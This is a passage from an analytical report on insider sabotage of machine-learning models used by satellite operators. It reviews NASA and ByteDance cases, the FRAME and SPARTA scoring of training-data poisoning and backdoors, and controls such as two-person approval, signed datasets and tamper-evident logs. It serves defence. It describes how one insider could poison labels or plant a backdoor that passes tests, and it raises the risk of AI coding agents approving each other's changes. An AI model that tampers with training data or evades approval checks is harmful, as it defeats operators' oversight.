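In the most serious case, a senior NASA scientist pleaded guilty to making false statements about a Chinese recruitment programme. In June 2021, a court sentenced the scientist to 30 days in prison and a $100,000 fine. Over almost eight years, the scientist, who also received an estimated $1.4 million over five years as a visiting professor at a Chinese university, had given Chinese researchers data, documents and advice on biosensors and let Chinese nationals into NASA facilities.

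For the other two cases, the audit mentions only an arrest and an indictment. The FBI accused a Texas A&M University researcher of a seven-year scheme to use NASA grants for the benefit of Chinese institutions. Prosecutors charged a University of Arkansas professor with hiding ties to Chinese universities and companies while accepting NASA money.

The scientist's case shows that a trusted person can pass on technical information for years, which is some evidence for the leakage risk. However, none of the three cases involved a learned model or the operation of a spacecraft. NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) also reports that in 2022 it closed three investigations into inappropriate associations with China and misuse of, or unauthorised access to, NASA computers and export-controlled information.

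The audit's findings on monitoring are more relevant to machine learning than the cases it describes. NASA's insider threat programme had one full-time government employee and two contractors, and it covered only classified systems. The vast majority of the agency's computer systems are unclassified, including many that hold critical infrastructure or other valuable assets. The programme would not have monitored an engineer who altered a model on an unclassified system, although ordinary network security might still have detected something.

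NASA agreed to assess the insider risk to its unclassified systems and planned to assemble a team for this by 1 December 2023, according to FedScoop's *NASA agrees to insider threat risk assessment of unclassified systems*.

### The intern at ByteDance

The closest public case to tampering with retraining comes from outside the space sector. In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern it accused of maliciously interfering with the training of models for a research project. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said this had not affected its commercial projects or its large models.

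ByteDance then sued the intern, asking for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) dates the alleged tampering to June and July and gives the alleged motive as dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. A Beijing district court accepted the case, according to the South China Morning Post. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that such a large claim against an intern is unusual in China. No ruling appears to have been reported, so most of the details remain one side's account.

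If ByteDance's account is right, a junior person with a workplace grievance could disrupt model training for weeks, so a malicious insider is a realistic threat even without recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. However, the alleged damage was to the training itself. ByteDance did not describe a backdoor or a model that passed its tests and then misbehaved in use.

Colleagues are most likely to notice interference that wastes their team's work. Someone who changed a few labels in a telemetry archive might never be prosecuted, so public cases probably overrepresent clumsy sabotage.

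### Counts of attacks

Counts of attacks on the space sector are large but provide little information about insiders. Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, found 407 cyber operations against the sector in 2025 by searching hundreds of Telegram channels, cybercriminal forums and other open sources.

This method is best at finding attacks that someone announces, sells or complains about. It could find an employee offering a password on a criminal forum, but the listing might not reveal that the seller is an employee. An engineer who quietly raises an alarm limit has no reason to post about it. The total of 407 therefore cannot be used as a rate of insider tampering, or even as an upper limit on it.

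Counts of "insider threats" can overstate sabotage because they often include honest mistakes. At NASA, recorded cases of improper computer use rose from 249 in 2017 to 1,103 in 2020. The most common problem was a failure to protect sensitive information, for example by sending it in an unencrypted email. Taylor and Feldman cite IBM research in which 83% of organisations reported insider threats, but that figure is too broad to measure how often employees commit sabotage.

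### How FRAME turns answers into a score

Since there are no incidents to count, Shigol and colleagues scored the risk with a method adapted from Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai's *FRAME* (2025), which rates attacks on machine-learning systems from 0 to 10.

Someone who knows the system first fills in a questionnaire with a particular attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. The questions cover how easily this attacker could change the training data or labels, how often the model is retrained, and how bad different kinds of failure would be. The software converts the answers about access and damage into numbers from 0 to 1.

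For each attack on its list, FRAME multiplies the scores of the conditions that the attack requires. It takes the logarithm of the result and rescales it so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. It then looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments. For a purely digital attack, the final score is

risk = 10 × scaled feasibility × success rate × impact

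An invented example shows how much the choice of attacker can change the risk score. Suppose an attack requires the ability to change training data, the ability to change labels, and knowledge of the training set. An outsider might score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 on these, which multiply to 0.02. A data engineer might score 1, 0.8 and 1, which multiply to 0.8. If feasibility across all attacks runs from 0.001 to 1 in both cases, the scaled values are 0.43 and 0.97. With a success rate of 0.9 and an impact of 0.95, the risk score is 3.7 for the outsider's attack and 8.3 for the engineer's.

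Shigol and colleagues made two changes for satellites. They added published attacks on space systems to FRAME's collection of experiments, and they added three sets of weights for how exposed a model is:

| Feature | Weights (higher means easier to attack) |
|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User equipment 1.0, ground segment 0.7, payload 0.4, bus 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
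| Owner | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

The reasoning behind the weights is plausible for attacks by outsiders. User equipment has exposed interfaces, while the bus is tightly integrated. Satellites in low orbit often use off-the-shelf parts and have short lives, which limits how much an operator spends to protect each one. Government missions have strict certification and active monitoring. Shigol and colleagues call the weights heuristic and say future work should calibrate them with expert surveys.

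### Five use cases and their scores

The team applied the method to five designs, each from a different publication:

- **Case A** is a group of learned agents that choose radio frequencies to avoid jamming in low orbit. Engineers train them on the ground and run them on board.
- **Case B** steers the beams of a geostationary communications satellite from on board.
- **Case C** decides which regions a satellite's beams should serve and on which frequencies.
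- **Case D** looks for interference in satellite signals at a network operations centre on the ground.
- **Case E** monitors temperatures, voltages, currents and other telemetry for signs of a fault.

The table gives the average scores from the paper's heatmap, which includes only the five highest-ranked attacks in each case. Integrity attacks make a model give wrong answers, availability attacks slow it down or make it unusable, and privacy attacks extract data or the model itself. A dash means the heatmap gives no score.

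| Case | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Anti-jamming | 6.97 | 6.45 | – |
| B. Beam steering | 9.03 | 8.64 | 8.73 |
| C. Beam and frequency allocation | 8.93 | – | – |
| D. Interference detection | 8.34 | – | 8.41 |
| E. Telemetry monitoring | 7.23 | 6.26 | 6.36 |

Targeted model poisoning ranked among the top five attacks in four of the five cases, more often than any other single attack, and had an average score of 8.42. A form of evasion, in which the attacker manipulates the input to a finished model, ranked among the top five in two cases and averaged 7.99.

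Shigol and colleagues conclude that integrity is the main concern and privacy a secondary one, but their scores support this less clearly than the wording suggests. Privacy attacks scored slightly higher on average than integrity attacks in case D, and the difference is less than one point in all three cases where both appear. However, these averages include only attacks in the top five, so they leave out low-scoring privacy attacks. These apparently include membership inference, which they say rarely affects operations directly.

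### Where the results do not fit together

The paper's abstract singles out anti-jamming and telemetry-based fault detection as especially vulnerable, but these two have the lowest integrity scores of the five cases in the heatmap. Someone who read only the abstract could therefore rank telemetry monitors near the top, although they are near the bottom by integrity score.

The text describes Case C as an onboard payload model, which would have a location weight of 0.4, but the heatmap labels it ground-based, which would have a weight of 0.7. If the score of 8.93 uses the ground-based weight, it may be too high for the system described in the text.

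The highest scores also belong to the least established technology. Cases B and C are both forms of beam hopping, and the same paper found no learned beam-hopping system in orbit. Shapira and colleagues had earlier used the original FRAME to assess a beam-hopping system, whose three highest scores were 7.39, 6.41 and 6.35. The new averages are higher, at about 9, even though the new weights describe barriers to access. The two sets of scores don't directly contradict each other, because the systems and answers differed, but the gap suggests that the scores depend heavily on how someone fills in the questionnaire.

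No one has tested FRAME against real attacks. Its developers asked the people behind six systems whether they agreed with the top-ranked threats, and asked three specialists to rate the results. The specialists gave an average accuracy score of 9 out of 10, but they had already seen FRAME's ranking. Their agreement shows that the ranking looked reasonable, but it doesn't show that the ranking can predict real attacks.

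The success rates have their own weaknesses. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision papers made up 56% of the original collection. When FRAME finds no close match for a system, it relies on less similar matches, so a telemetry model's score may be partly based on experiments on photographs.

### Whose attack does the score describe?

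The paper's main text describes the six tiers of attacker but does not assign one to any of the five cases. This is a serious omission because the answers to the original FRAME questionnaire depend on who the attacker is. Without knowing whose access the answers describe, a reader cannot tell whether the figure of 8.42 applies to an insider.

Shigol and colleagues call the attack "black-box interactive decision-based targeted model poisoning", which suggests that it may not cover every insider. "Black-box" means that the attacker cannot see inside the model, and "decision-based" means that the attacker sees only its final answers. A partner who can submit model updates but not inspect the result might fit this description. A developer with the weights and training code on a work computer has much more access, and FRAME lists that developer's attack separately, as a white-box attack.

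The word "poisoning" can also mislead, because FRAME uses "model poisoning" for changes to the model's parameters. It scores data poisoning separately and has separate entries for backdoors. The score of 8.42 therefore does not apply to the backdoors in ESA's competition or to false labels in an archive, although both could cause similar damage.

The weights fit insiders even less well. If they multiply together, a ground model on a private low-orbit mission gets

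0.7 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.56

and a model on the bus of a government satellite in geostationary orbit gets

0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.014

The first model would then be 40 times as exposed as the second. A large difference is believable if the attacker is an outsider. But a developer who prepares the official model file for the government satellite does not have to break into the bus, because colleagues will upload the file. The orbit's height does not affect the developer's access either.

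The owner's weight may still matter, because a well-monitored organisation watches its employees as well as its network, but 0.2 for all government missions seems too optimistic. NASA's audit found that an agency's insider programme can meet every federal requirement and still not cover most of the agency's systems. It would be more useful to ask which stages of the pipeline one person can change, and who else would see the change.

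Shigol and colleagues report that they tried several alternative weights and that integrity attacks always ranked first, although the absolute scores changed. Both examples they give change the weight for geostationary orbit, one lowering it to 0.4 and the other raising it to 0.9. Neither tests the important case for an insider, in which a model on the spacecraft bus is as easy to alter as one on the ground.

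The ranking may also have stayed stable because of the arithmetic. If a weight applies equally to every attack on a system, changing it cannot alter their order. Multiplying all the feasibility scores by the same number shifts their logarithms equally, and the rescaling step removes that shift. Applying the weight after rescaling would raise or lower all the scores together. The test therefore provides little support for the particular values chosen.

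### SPARTA's notional risk values

SPARTA's scores of 14, 9 and 9 for poisoned training data can't be compared directly with the 8.42 out of 10, because the two scales measure different things.

The Aerospace Corporation's *Notional Risk Scores* explains how SPARTA's scale works. Experts rate each technique's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then look up the score in a five-by-five grid taken from NASA guidance. The grid's scores run from 1 to 25, but they are not the two ratings multiplied together. Scores up to 10 count as low risk, 11 to 19 as medium and 20 to 25 as high.

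High criticality covers military, intelligence and other critical missions. Medium covers civil, scientific, weather and commercial missions, and low covers academic and research systems. Poisoning therefore counts as a medium risk for a spy satellite but a low one for a weather satellite. Some related techniques score much higher:

| SPARTA technique | High criticality | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
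| Poison training data | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Poison training to evade detection | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Compromise assembly, test or launch | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| Compromise a partner's site | 24 | 21 | 17 |
| Compromise an update to a spacecraft in orbit | 24 | 21 | 17 |
| Send malicious commands through a valid ground station | 25 | 24 | 21 |

The first two rows could describe the same act. An insider who teaches a telemetry monitor to ignore a fault has poisoned its training data, and may have done so to hide an attack. An analyst for a civil mission would record a low risk of 9 or a medium risk of 15, depending on which row they chose.

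The table also helps reconcile SPARTA with FRAME. FRAME compares attacks on machine learning with one another, while SPARTA compares them with every other way to attack a spacecraft. Poisoning can be one of the worst threats to a model and still be a smaller threat to the mission than a false command. This will change if operators let models control spacecraft without a person checking the result.

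SPARTA's likelihood rating accounts for the attacker's ability, unlike the weights for satellites in FRAME. It uses seven levels, with insiders fourth, above small hacker teams and below large, well-organised ones. These levels reflect skill and resources, but an insider's main advantage is access. A junior engineer with write permission to an archive may need very little skill to poison it.

The Aerospace Corporation calls the scores a starting point and expects each mission to adjust them. Ear and colleagues, one of whom works for the corporation, did this for the 2008 Terra attack. Their hypothetical analyst assumed a capable state attacker, raised the likelihood of a ground-system compromise from 4 to 5, and decided that medium risks were tolerable. The method correctly identified the techniques used in the real attack. It also led the analyst to accept the risk of an attack on the satellite's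 scientific data, because that risk was rated medium.

Poisoning scores 14, which is below the threshold even for the most critical missions, so a team that followed the example exactly would add no countermeasures for it either. An operator that relies on learned models should raise the score before applying such a threshold, or it may leave out protection it needs.

### From a risk score to a probability

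Neither scale gives the chance that an attack will happen in a given year. A rough estimate would start with the number of people who have enough access and the rate at which such people attempt sabotage. If n people each have a yearly chance p of trying, and act independently, the chance of at least one attempt in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Take an invented mission that lasts 10 years and gives 50 people, including suppliers' staff, enough access to change a model:

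| Yearly chance per person | Chance of at least one attempt in 10 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% |

No published figure shows which row is right. NASA's Inspector General closed three relevant investigations in 2022, and tens of thousands of employees and contractors have access to the agency's non-public systems, facilities and networks. That is very roughly one investigation per 10,000 people, or fewer. But the investigations were not about sabotaging models, a case can be closed without being proven, and the count excludes undetected misuse.

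The middle row is therefore a reasonable assumption for planning, but it should not be quoted as a finding. An attempt may also fail, or do no harm because controllers ignore the model's advice. The operator has more control over how many people have access than over their motives. If only 5 of the 50 people could change the model, the figure in the middle row would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%.

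## Which access controls stop one person from changing a model alone?

If only 5 people can change a model instead of 50, sabotage is less likely, but each of the five can still act alone. To prevent this, an operator has to set permissions so that every change needs at least two people. The space sector has published rules of this kind for commands and flight software, but they don't cover training data, labels or test sets, where an insider can do a model just as much harm.

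### Least privilege and separation of duties

ECSS's *Security in space systems lifecycles* (2023), the public draft of a European security standard, defines the two basic principles. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access needed for its function. Separation of duties means that no user has enough privileges to misuse the system alone.

Under least privilege, a mission with a learned telemetry monitor might let its data engineer write to the cleaned archive but not to the original downlink recordings. Flight-control engineers could label events but not edit readings. The model developer could read the labels and readings but not install a model on the operations servers. These limits keep people out of each other's stages, but each person still fully controls their own. For example, a flight-control engineer needs permission to label faults and can use it to mark a fault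 as normal.

Separation of duties can stop one person from changing a model alone, and the ECSS draft describes a static and a dynamic form. In the static form, the organisation names roles that one person may never hold together, such as administrator of the login system and administrator of the database. A machine-learning team could apply this by barring anyone who trains a model from maintaining its test set. In the dynamic form, the software checks each action as it happens, for example by holding a relabelled event until a different engineer approves it. The dynamic form suits small teams better, because two people can approve each other's work without dividing every job between them.

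### Independent review before a change takes effect

Programmers have a well-tested version of this check, which the Aerospace Corporation describes in SPARTA's entry on development environments, CM0004. The repository blocks direct changes to the main version of the code, as well as forced overwrites and deletions. Security checks must pass, and someone independent must review critical code before anyone merges or releases it.

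Data is harder to review than code because a reviewer can read 20 changed lines of a program but not a million changed readings. The review software therefore has to summarise the effect of a data change. In the invented sensor example, software that recalculated the alarm threshold before accepting the labels would show the reviewer the rise from 23.0 to 25.2, so the reviewer would not have to find each false label.

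ESA's whole telemetry benchmark has only 844 labelled events, so label changes are few enough for a reviewer to read one by one. The reviewer could compare each changed label with the anomaly report and the command log in a few minutes.

Because people can't approve every new reading, the archive can accept new telemetry automatically from the downlink and require approval only when someone changes old readings or the rules that clean and select them. Most honest work would go on as before, but rewriting last year's battery data, for example, would require a colleague's agreement.

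The system must also enforce approval technically, rather than rely only on a form that people fill in. Requirement SPR-417 in the Aerospace Corporation's *Masquerading as an authorized entity in order to gain access/Insider Threat* calls for automated mechanisms that block a change until the designated approvals arrive, record proposed and completed changes, and flag any proposal that has waited too long for a decision.

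### Signed datasets, signed models and provenance records

A digital signature protects data after approval. The software computes a fingerprint of the dataset with a hash function H, and the approver signs it with a private key:

fingerprint = H(dataset)

signature = Sign(private key, fingerprint)

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed even one reading. A mission could require signatures from both the data engineer and a flight-control engineer, and set up the training server so that no run can start without both. Engineers can sign model files in the same way.

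According to the Aerospace Corporation, a valid signature shows that an authorised identity signed the software and that nobody has modified it since. It does not show that the software is harmless, because a developer can plant a backdoor in a model before signing it and the signature will still be valid.

An old model's signature also stays valid, so an insider could reinstall last year's monitor, which may miss newer faults, and still pass the signature check. The operator needs a separate control on rollbacks, such as a list of the versions currently allowed to run.

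The provenance record connects these signatures. For each model, it should contain at least:

- the fingerprints of the training data, labels, test set and starting model
- the versions of the training code and libraries
- the settings, including the random seed and the order in which the software used the examples
- the test results
- the accounts that started the run, approved its inputs and released the model

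The training server should write this record. If the developer writes it, the developer can describe a clean run and deliver a different model.

A good record also helps after an attack. If an engineer discovers that someone altered a week of telemetry two years ago, the operator can use the record to list every model trained on that week and every model fine-tuned from one of those. But the record cannot show that the telemetry was true when the archive received it, or that a signed label was correct.

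### Logs that their subjects cannot edit

An administrator who can edit the training server's log can remove the evidence of a change. Requirement SPR-525 therefore separates the roles of viewing, exporting and administering logs, according to the Aerospace Corporation. It also provides for "break-glass" access, which lets someone in quickly during an emergency but records everything they do.

Operators can make edits visible by linking the entries. Each entry's fingerprint includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

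fᵢ = H(entryᵢ, fᵢ₋₁)

Changing entry 100 then changes every fingerprint from 100 onwards. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the log server should regularly send its latest fingerprint to a system that another team runs. The administrator would have to alter both systems to hide the edit.

A log designed for ordinary IT may miss events that matter for model security. It might show that an engineer opened the labelling tool but not that the label on a reset changed from "anomaly" to "rare nominal event". Useful entries include the old and new values of each changed label, changes to alert status and alarm limits, training runs, and downloads of model weights.

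SPR-517 requires operators to compare control-room sessions with the schedule of spacecraft passes and to raise an alert about any access outside that schedule. A machine-learning team could likewise compare training runs with its retraining schedule. An unscheduled run may have an innocent explanation, but someone other than the person who started it should ask why it was started.

### When staff leave

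The Aerospace Corporation lists several requirements for when a person leaves an organisation. One requires the organisation to disable the person's access within a time limit, in minutes, that each mission sets, while another fixes the limit at three minutes. The organisation must also revoke the person's credentials and keep records of the revocation. The spacecraft's onboard software must accept updates to its access lists, reject commands from revoked identities and log each rejection.

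Three minutes is achievable for a central login, but a model developer usually has other ways in, such as keys to cloud storage, access tokens saved in scripts, a signing key and automated jobs that the developer created. The team needs a list of these before the developer's last day. People who move to another job in the same organisation should also lose their old permissions, or long-serving staff will accumulate access to every stage.

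Removing a contractor's access on time is harder, because their employer may not tell the operator when they leave. The contract should require that notice. For external service providers as a whole, SPR-465 requires the spacecraft to be able to withdraw access within one contact, which usually means the next pass over a ground station.

Removing a person's access when they leave prevents new changes but does not remove a backdoor they have already planted. It is therefore sensible to review their recent label changes, training runs and data exports at that time.

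### Accounts held by software

Automated retraining needs an account that can read the archive and write a new model. A program cannot confirm a login on a phone, so its password or key often sits in a configuration file. Anyone who can read the file can log in as the program, and the log will show the program's name.

An earlier version of the Aerospace Corporation's *SPARTA Countermeasures* included an inventory of people and assets in the development environment but did not mention software accounts. The current version of countermeasure CM0004 covers these accounts under the term "non-human identities". It requires managed identities for automated work, credentials with limited scope, protected secrets and a set period after which credentials change or expire.

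Applied to a telemetry model, these rules could give the following permissions:

| Software account | Access it needs | Access it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry import | Add new readings | Change or delete old readings |
| Retraining job | Read approved data, save candidate models | Change labels, alarm limits or test sets; release a model |
| Test job | Read candidate models and the test set, save results | Change either of them |
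| Installation job | Install a model that has two valid approvals | Create or sign approvals |
| AI coding agent | Propose changes under its own name | Approve changes or use a person's account |

The last row matters more as AI agents take over programming work. If an engineer's agent writes a change to the cleaning script and another of that engineer's agents approves it, one person has controlled the whole process. An agent can still help the reviewer, for example by listing labels that disagree with the command log, but it should not count as the second person under any two-person rule.

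### SPARTA's insider programme and two-person rule

SPARTA's two main entries on insiders are CM0052, *Insider Threat Protection*, and CM0054, *Two-Person Rule*. According to the Aerospace Corporation, the insider programme in CM0052 combines staff vetting, access management, monitoring and incident response. It runs for the whole mission because vetting people only when they join is not enough.

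A related requirement, SPR-347, calls for an incident team from several disciplines. For a learned model, the team should include a machine-learning engineer and someone who knows the spacecraft, because a security officer may not see why a single label changed shortly before retraining deserves attention.

CM0054 requires two separately authorised people for access to systems that can command the spacecraft and for reprogramming the flight computer. Neither may be able to complete an action alone, and the other person has to independently review and approve the specific action. Both can be in the same room, or one can take part remotely through an authenticated system. A mission that applies the rule to only some functions has to document which functions it left out, what protects them instead and who accepted the risk.

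Two-person control is much older than machine learning. *Two-Person Control*, from the US nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, reviews the origins of the practice and its use in several modern industries.

The Aerospace Corporation has written some of these controls as numbered requirements that a mission can copy into its specifications. SPR-93 requires multi-factor authorisation for updates to the spacecraft's operating system and applications, changes to task scheduling, and new or changed command sequences stored on board. It would normally cover updates to a model that runs as part of an onboard application.

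SPR-97 is stricter but narrower, applying only to commands with irreversible consequences. The spacecraft must verify two independent cryptographic approvals before it carries out such a command, then record both approvers, the time and the outcome. Installing a new model would rarely qualify, because the operator can usually go back to the old one. But the same mechanism would work well for releasing a model.

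Under another requirement, SPR-394, all changes to the spacecraft's configuration need a two-person rule or something similar, along with documented approval from a change control board.

### Where the rules stop

SPARTA's entry on poisoned training data lists eight countermeasures: training-data integrity, least privilege, a list of approved programs, backups, onboard intrusion detection, fault management, a safe mode for cyberattacks, and segmentation, which separates parts of the system from one another. In November 2026, the entry did not list the insider programme, the two-person rule or development-environment security.

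The Aerospace Corporation's page on insider programmes also does not link to poisoning, so an engineer who starts from either topic and follows the links will probably not connect the two.

Among the listed countermeasures, least privilege reduces the number of people who can poison a dataset. The entry on training-data integrity calls for controls along the whole pipeline and prioritises preventing unauthorised changes. But the labelling engineer's account is authorised, so a control that checks only for unauthorised changes would miss a false label entered from that account.

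SPARTA also has a page for a general US control that requires two people to authorise changes to system components and system-level information. Those terms are broad enough to include a training set. The page does not appear to link the control to any countermeasure, requirement or attack.

SPR-93 may not require two people. The Aerospace Corporation's guidance counts the upload as one check and a signature, hash or checksum as another, and mentions a two-person rule as one option. A model poisoned by its developer would still pass the checksum.

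The same guidance suggests that a two-person rule may be inappropriate for development work that someone later reviews, since an attacker would already need a collaborator. That argument is reasonable for source code, which the reviewer can read, but much weaker for a model, because an honest reviewer can test a backdoored model, find good scores and approve it.

Adding the missing links could have an odd side effect. SPARTA calculates a countermeasure's priority as

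priority score = feasibility × cost ÷ efficacy

and a lower score means a higher priority. According to the Aerospace Corporation, efficacy depends on the average risk score of the attacks that the countermeasure addresses. Poisoning scores 14 for the most critical missions, while the two-person rule already covers an attack that scores 25. Linking the rule to poisoning could therefore lower its average and make it look less urgent, even though it would have gained a use. ExecutiveGov reports that the resulting ranking has three tiers, from measures for nearly every mission to protections for high-value assets. A mission that relies on learned models should not treat the tiers as a substitute for its own assessment.

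### One pipeline under two sets of rules

This example uses an invented mission with a telemetry monitor on the ground and a smaller version on board. The mission applies SPARTA's rules only to the items they list, so it has two-person control of commands and spacecraft changes, and independent review of critical code. The training server cannot command the spacecraft. The table shows where one account is enough to alter the model or the test it must pass. The last column adds a second approval for training data, labels, test sets and release.

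| Pipeline stage | Who works there | Rules as written | With the second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry archive | Data engineer | **One account** | Two people |
| Labels and alert status | Flight-control engineer | **One account** | Two people |
| Training code | Model developer | Two people | Two people |
| Training run and weights | Model developer or retraining job | **One account** | **One account** |
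| Test set | Model developer | **One account** | Two people |
| Release to the ground servers | System administrator | **One account** | Two people |
| Upload to the spacecraft | Flight controller | Two people | Two people |

Under the rules as written, one account is enough to change the model at five of the seven stages. The two protected stages don't make up for the others, because a flight controller and a colleague can follow every step of the upload procedure and still send a model that someone poisoned months earlier. The ground version has even less protection because it is never uploaded.

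Even with the second approval, a developer who trains the model on a personal workstation can edit the weights afterwards, and the person approving the release will see only a file and its test results. The operator can prevent this by training the release version on a server where no developer can change the finished model. The server would take only approved inputs, sign its output and save the provenance record.

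The server's administrator could still change the training software or copy the signing key, so changes to the server's configuration also need two people, and another team should keep its logs. The operator will eventually run out of separate teams to add such checks, so the aim is to reduce what it must trust from five separate stages to one well-guarded server.

Alarm limits and retraining settings need a second approval too. The simplest solution is to store them with the training code, so that they go through the same review.

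### Collusion, shared accounts and unread approvals

Two people can collude to get around dual authorisation. NIST's guidance on the control, which myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization* reproduces, suggests rotating the duty to make this harder. An insider whose changes always go to the same approver has to recruit only that person. If the software chooses an approver at random from five colleagues, an insider with one accomplice among them has a one-in-five chance of getting that accomplice on each attempt. The insider could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the change until the software chose the accomplice, so the software should send a resubmitted change to the same approver and log every withdrawal.

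Approvals given without reading are probably the bigger weakness. Let s be the chance that the approver fails to stop an insider, and keep the earlier estimate's mission of n = 50 people over t = 10 years, with a yearly chance p of 1 in 10,000 that each of them tries. The chance of at least one attempt getting through is

1 − (1 − p × s)^(n × t)

| Invented case | s | Chance over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
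| No second approval | 1 | 4.9% |
| Half of approvals go through unread, no collusion | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| One insider in 20 finds a willing approver, who would otherwise have stopped the change | 0.05 | 0.25% |

In this example, inattention does ten times as much damage as collusion. The remedy is to require fewer approvals and make each one easier to judge. An approver who receives 200 routine changes a day will click through them, but one who receives three, each with the old label, the new label, the reason and the effect on the alarm threshold, has a fair chance of noticing a false one. A team can also test approvers by occasionally submitting an obviously bad change, as long as the software prevents it from reaching the real model.

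Shared credentials defeat the two-person rule. If two engineers know each other's passwords, or the whole night shift uses one login, one person can give both approvals. The Aerospace Corporation says the rule depends on linking each action to an individual and preventing shared accounts. Giving each person a physical security key helps, because lending a key is more noticeable than telling someone a password. People often share accounts because getting their own takes weeks, so creating accounts faster may reduce sharing more than another warning would.

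NIST's guidance also warns that dual authorisation can be risky where safety requires an immediate response. This should rarely be a problem for a telemetry monitor, since controllers can switch it off and rely on their older limit checks. One person could have permission to switch the model off, while any change to it would still need two people. The software should alert the rest of the team whenever someone switches the model off, because an insider might do so to stop its alerts.

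### Small teams

A university satellite team may have three people, only one of whom understands the model. Such a team can't separate roles across seven pipeline stages. It could still require a second approval for changes to old data, labels, the test set and releases, but not for other changes.

The approver does not need to be a machine-learning expert. A flight controller can judge whether a reset was routine. Anyone on the team can check that a change matches an agreed request and that the test set's fingerprint is the same as last time. A non-expert would not recognise a subtle backdoor, but an expert might also miss it.

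If nobody else is available, the team can ask a partner university, the customer or the ground-station provider to approve releases. Alternatively, the software can announce each change to the whole team and wait a day before applying it. This is weaker than an approval because the change goes ahead if nobody responds, but it gives the others a chance to object and would also catch many honest mistakes. The team should record the compromise and who accepted it, as CM0054 requires for commanding.

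### Monitoring and trust

An insider-threat programme can damage the trust that a control room depends on. The Aerospace Corporation's requirements include training staff to recognise and report signs of an insider threat, and the guidance behind them recommends behavioural analysis. Engineers who think colleagues are reporting on them may stop admitting mistakes, and many corrections to labels and alerts begin with such an admission. Heavy surveillance could also create the kind of grievance that ByteDance said motivated its former intern.

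The operator can avoid much of this harm by monitoring changes to the model instead of the private behaviour of staff. A log of who changed a label contains no information about anyone's debts or politics. The rules should also apply to everyone, including managers, so that a request for approval does not imply suspicion. Staff should know what the logs contain and who can read them.

The two-person rule also protects honest employees. An employee being threatened by a criminal can truthfully say that no one can make the change alone. After an unexplained failure, the approval records can clear an engineer who might otherwise be blamed by colleagues. These benefits are plausible, but no study seems to have measured how such controls affect sabotage or morale in a satellite machine-learning team.

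The requirements also include decoys, such as fake credentials and repositories that raise an alarm when someone uses them. Decoys can catch an intruder or a curious insider who goes exploring. They are unlikely to catch a labelling engineer who stays within their normal duties, and staff who discover one may feel their employer tried to trap them. A second approval is more useful for protecting labels and training data.

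### Who has to do any of this?

SPARTA is voluntary. Whether an operator must have any of these controls depends on its contracts, its customers and the countries where it works. The table summarises the main laws and standards.

| Law or standard | Status in late 2026 | Does it reach training data? |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS security standard | Final since July 2024; binds a supplier when the contract includes it | Not by name, but its general scope includes ground systems and development |
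| ECSS machine-learning handbook | Published in November 2024; guidance only | As advice on developing and testing models |
| NASA protection standard and best-practices guide | The standard applies to NASA programmes; the guide is advice | No specific rule; the emphasis is on spacecraft and command links |
| US Space Policy Directive 5 | Policy from 2020; not binding on private operators | Only through general protection of ground information systems |
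| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 | Law since December 2025; contractors' duties depend on later procurement rules | Yes, it names data poisoning |
| EU NIS2 directive | In force since 2023; applies through national laws | Not by name, but it covers data on an operator's systems |
| Proposed EU Space Act | Proposed in June 2025, with duties planned from 2030 | Not by name |

ECSS's *Security in space systems lifecycles* (2024), numbered E-ST-80C, covers the ground segment and the security of the development process as well as the spacecraft, so a training server would be hard to exclude. Its 2023 draft, numbered Q-ST-80-10C, listed data corruption, unauthorised access and supply-chain attacks among common threats, but had no separate heading for machine learning. A supplier could follow the general principles carefully without considering the labels on training data.

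The machine-learning handbook, E-HB-40-02A (ECSS, 2024), is more relevant. It classifies the ways machine learning can fail and includes measures of model quality and tests for a model after optimisation. A handbook's advice is not binding, so a customer who wants to enforce it has to write it into the contract.

NASA's space system protection standard, NASA-STD-1006, focuses on matters such as encrypting commands. NASA's best-practices guide is broader and includes a recommendation on preventing unauthorised access to critical spacecraft subsystems, which SPARTA links to the insider programme. That recommendation does not cover a ground-based telemetry monitor.

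Space Policy Directive 5, which the White House issued in September 2020, says operators should protect ground systems from malicious access and train staff in precautions against insider threats. But it consists of principles, and leaves agencies to turn them into rules where they have the authority.

The US defence authorisation act comes closest to addressing insider threats in this field. It directs the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, and lists insider threats and data poisoning among the risks to cover. The act itself does not require a satellite contractor to have two people approve a label. That requirement would have to come from the framework and the contracts that apply it.

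The EU's NIS2 directive covers many operators of ground infrastructure for space services, but generally exempts small companies. It requires measures on access control, staff security and suppliers, and protects the integrity of stored data. A regulator could reasonably apply that integrity protection to a telemetry archive. Several countries missed the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law, so an operator has to check the rules in each country where it works.

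The EU Space Act is a proposed regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities (Airbus, 2025). Its duties are planned to start in 2030, so it does not oblige operators to protect training data now. Airbus also points to a German guideline on information security for space systems. ExecutiveGov reports that SPARTA's maintainers have matched their countermeasures to this guideline. IEEE 3536, a newer standard published in July 2026, sets out a process for designing secure spacecraft components (IEEE, 2026). Because it focuses on component design, it probably does not include rules about who may relabel telemetry.

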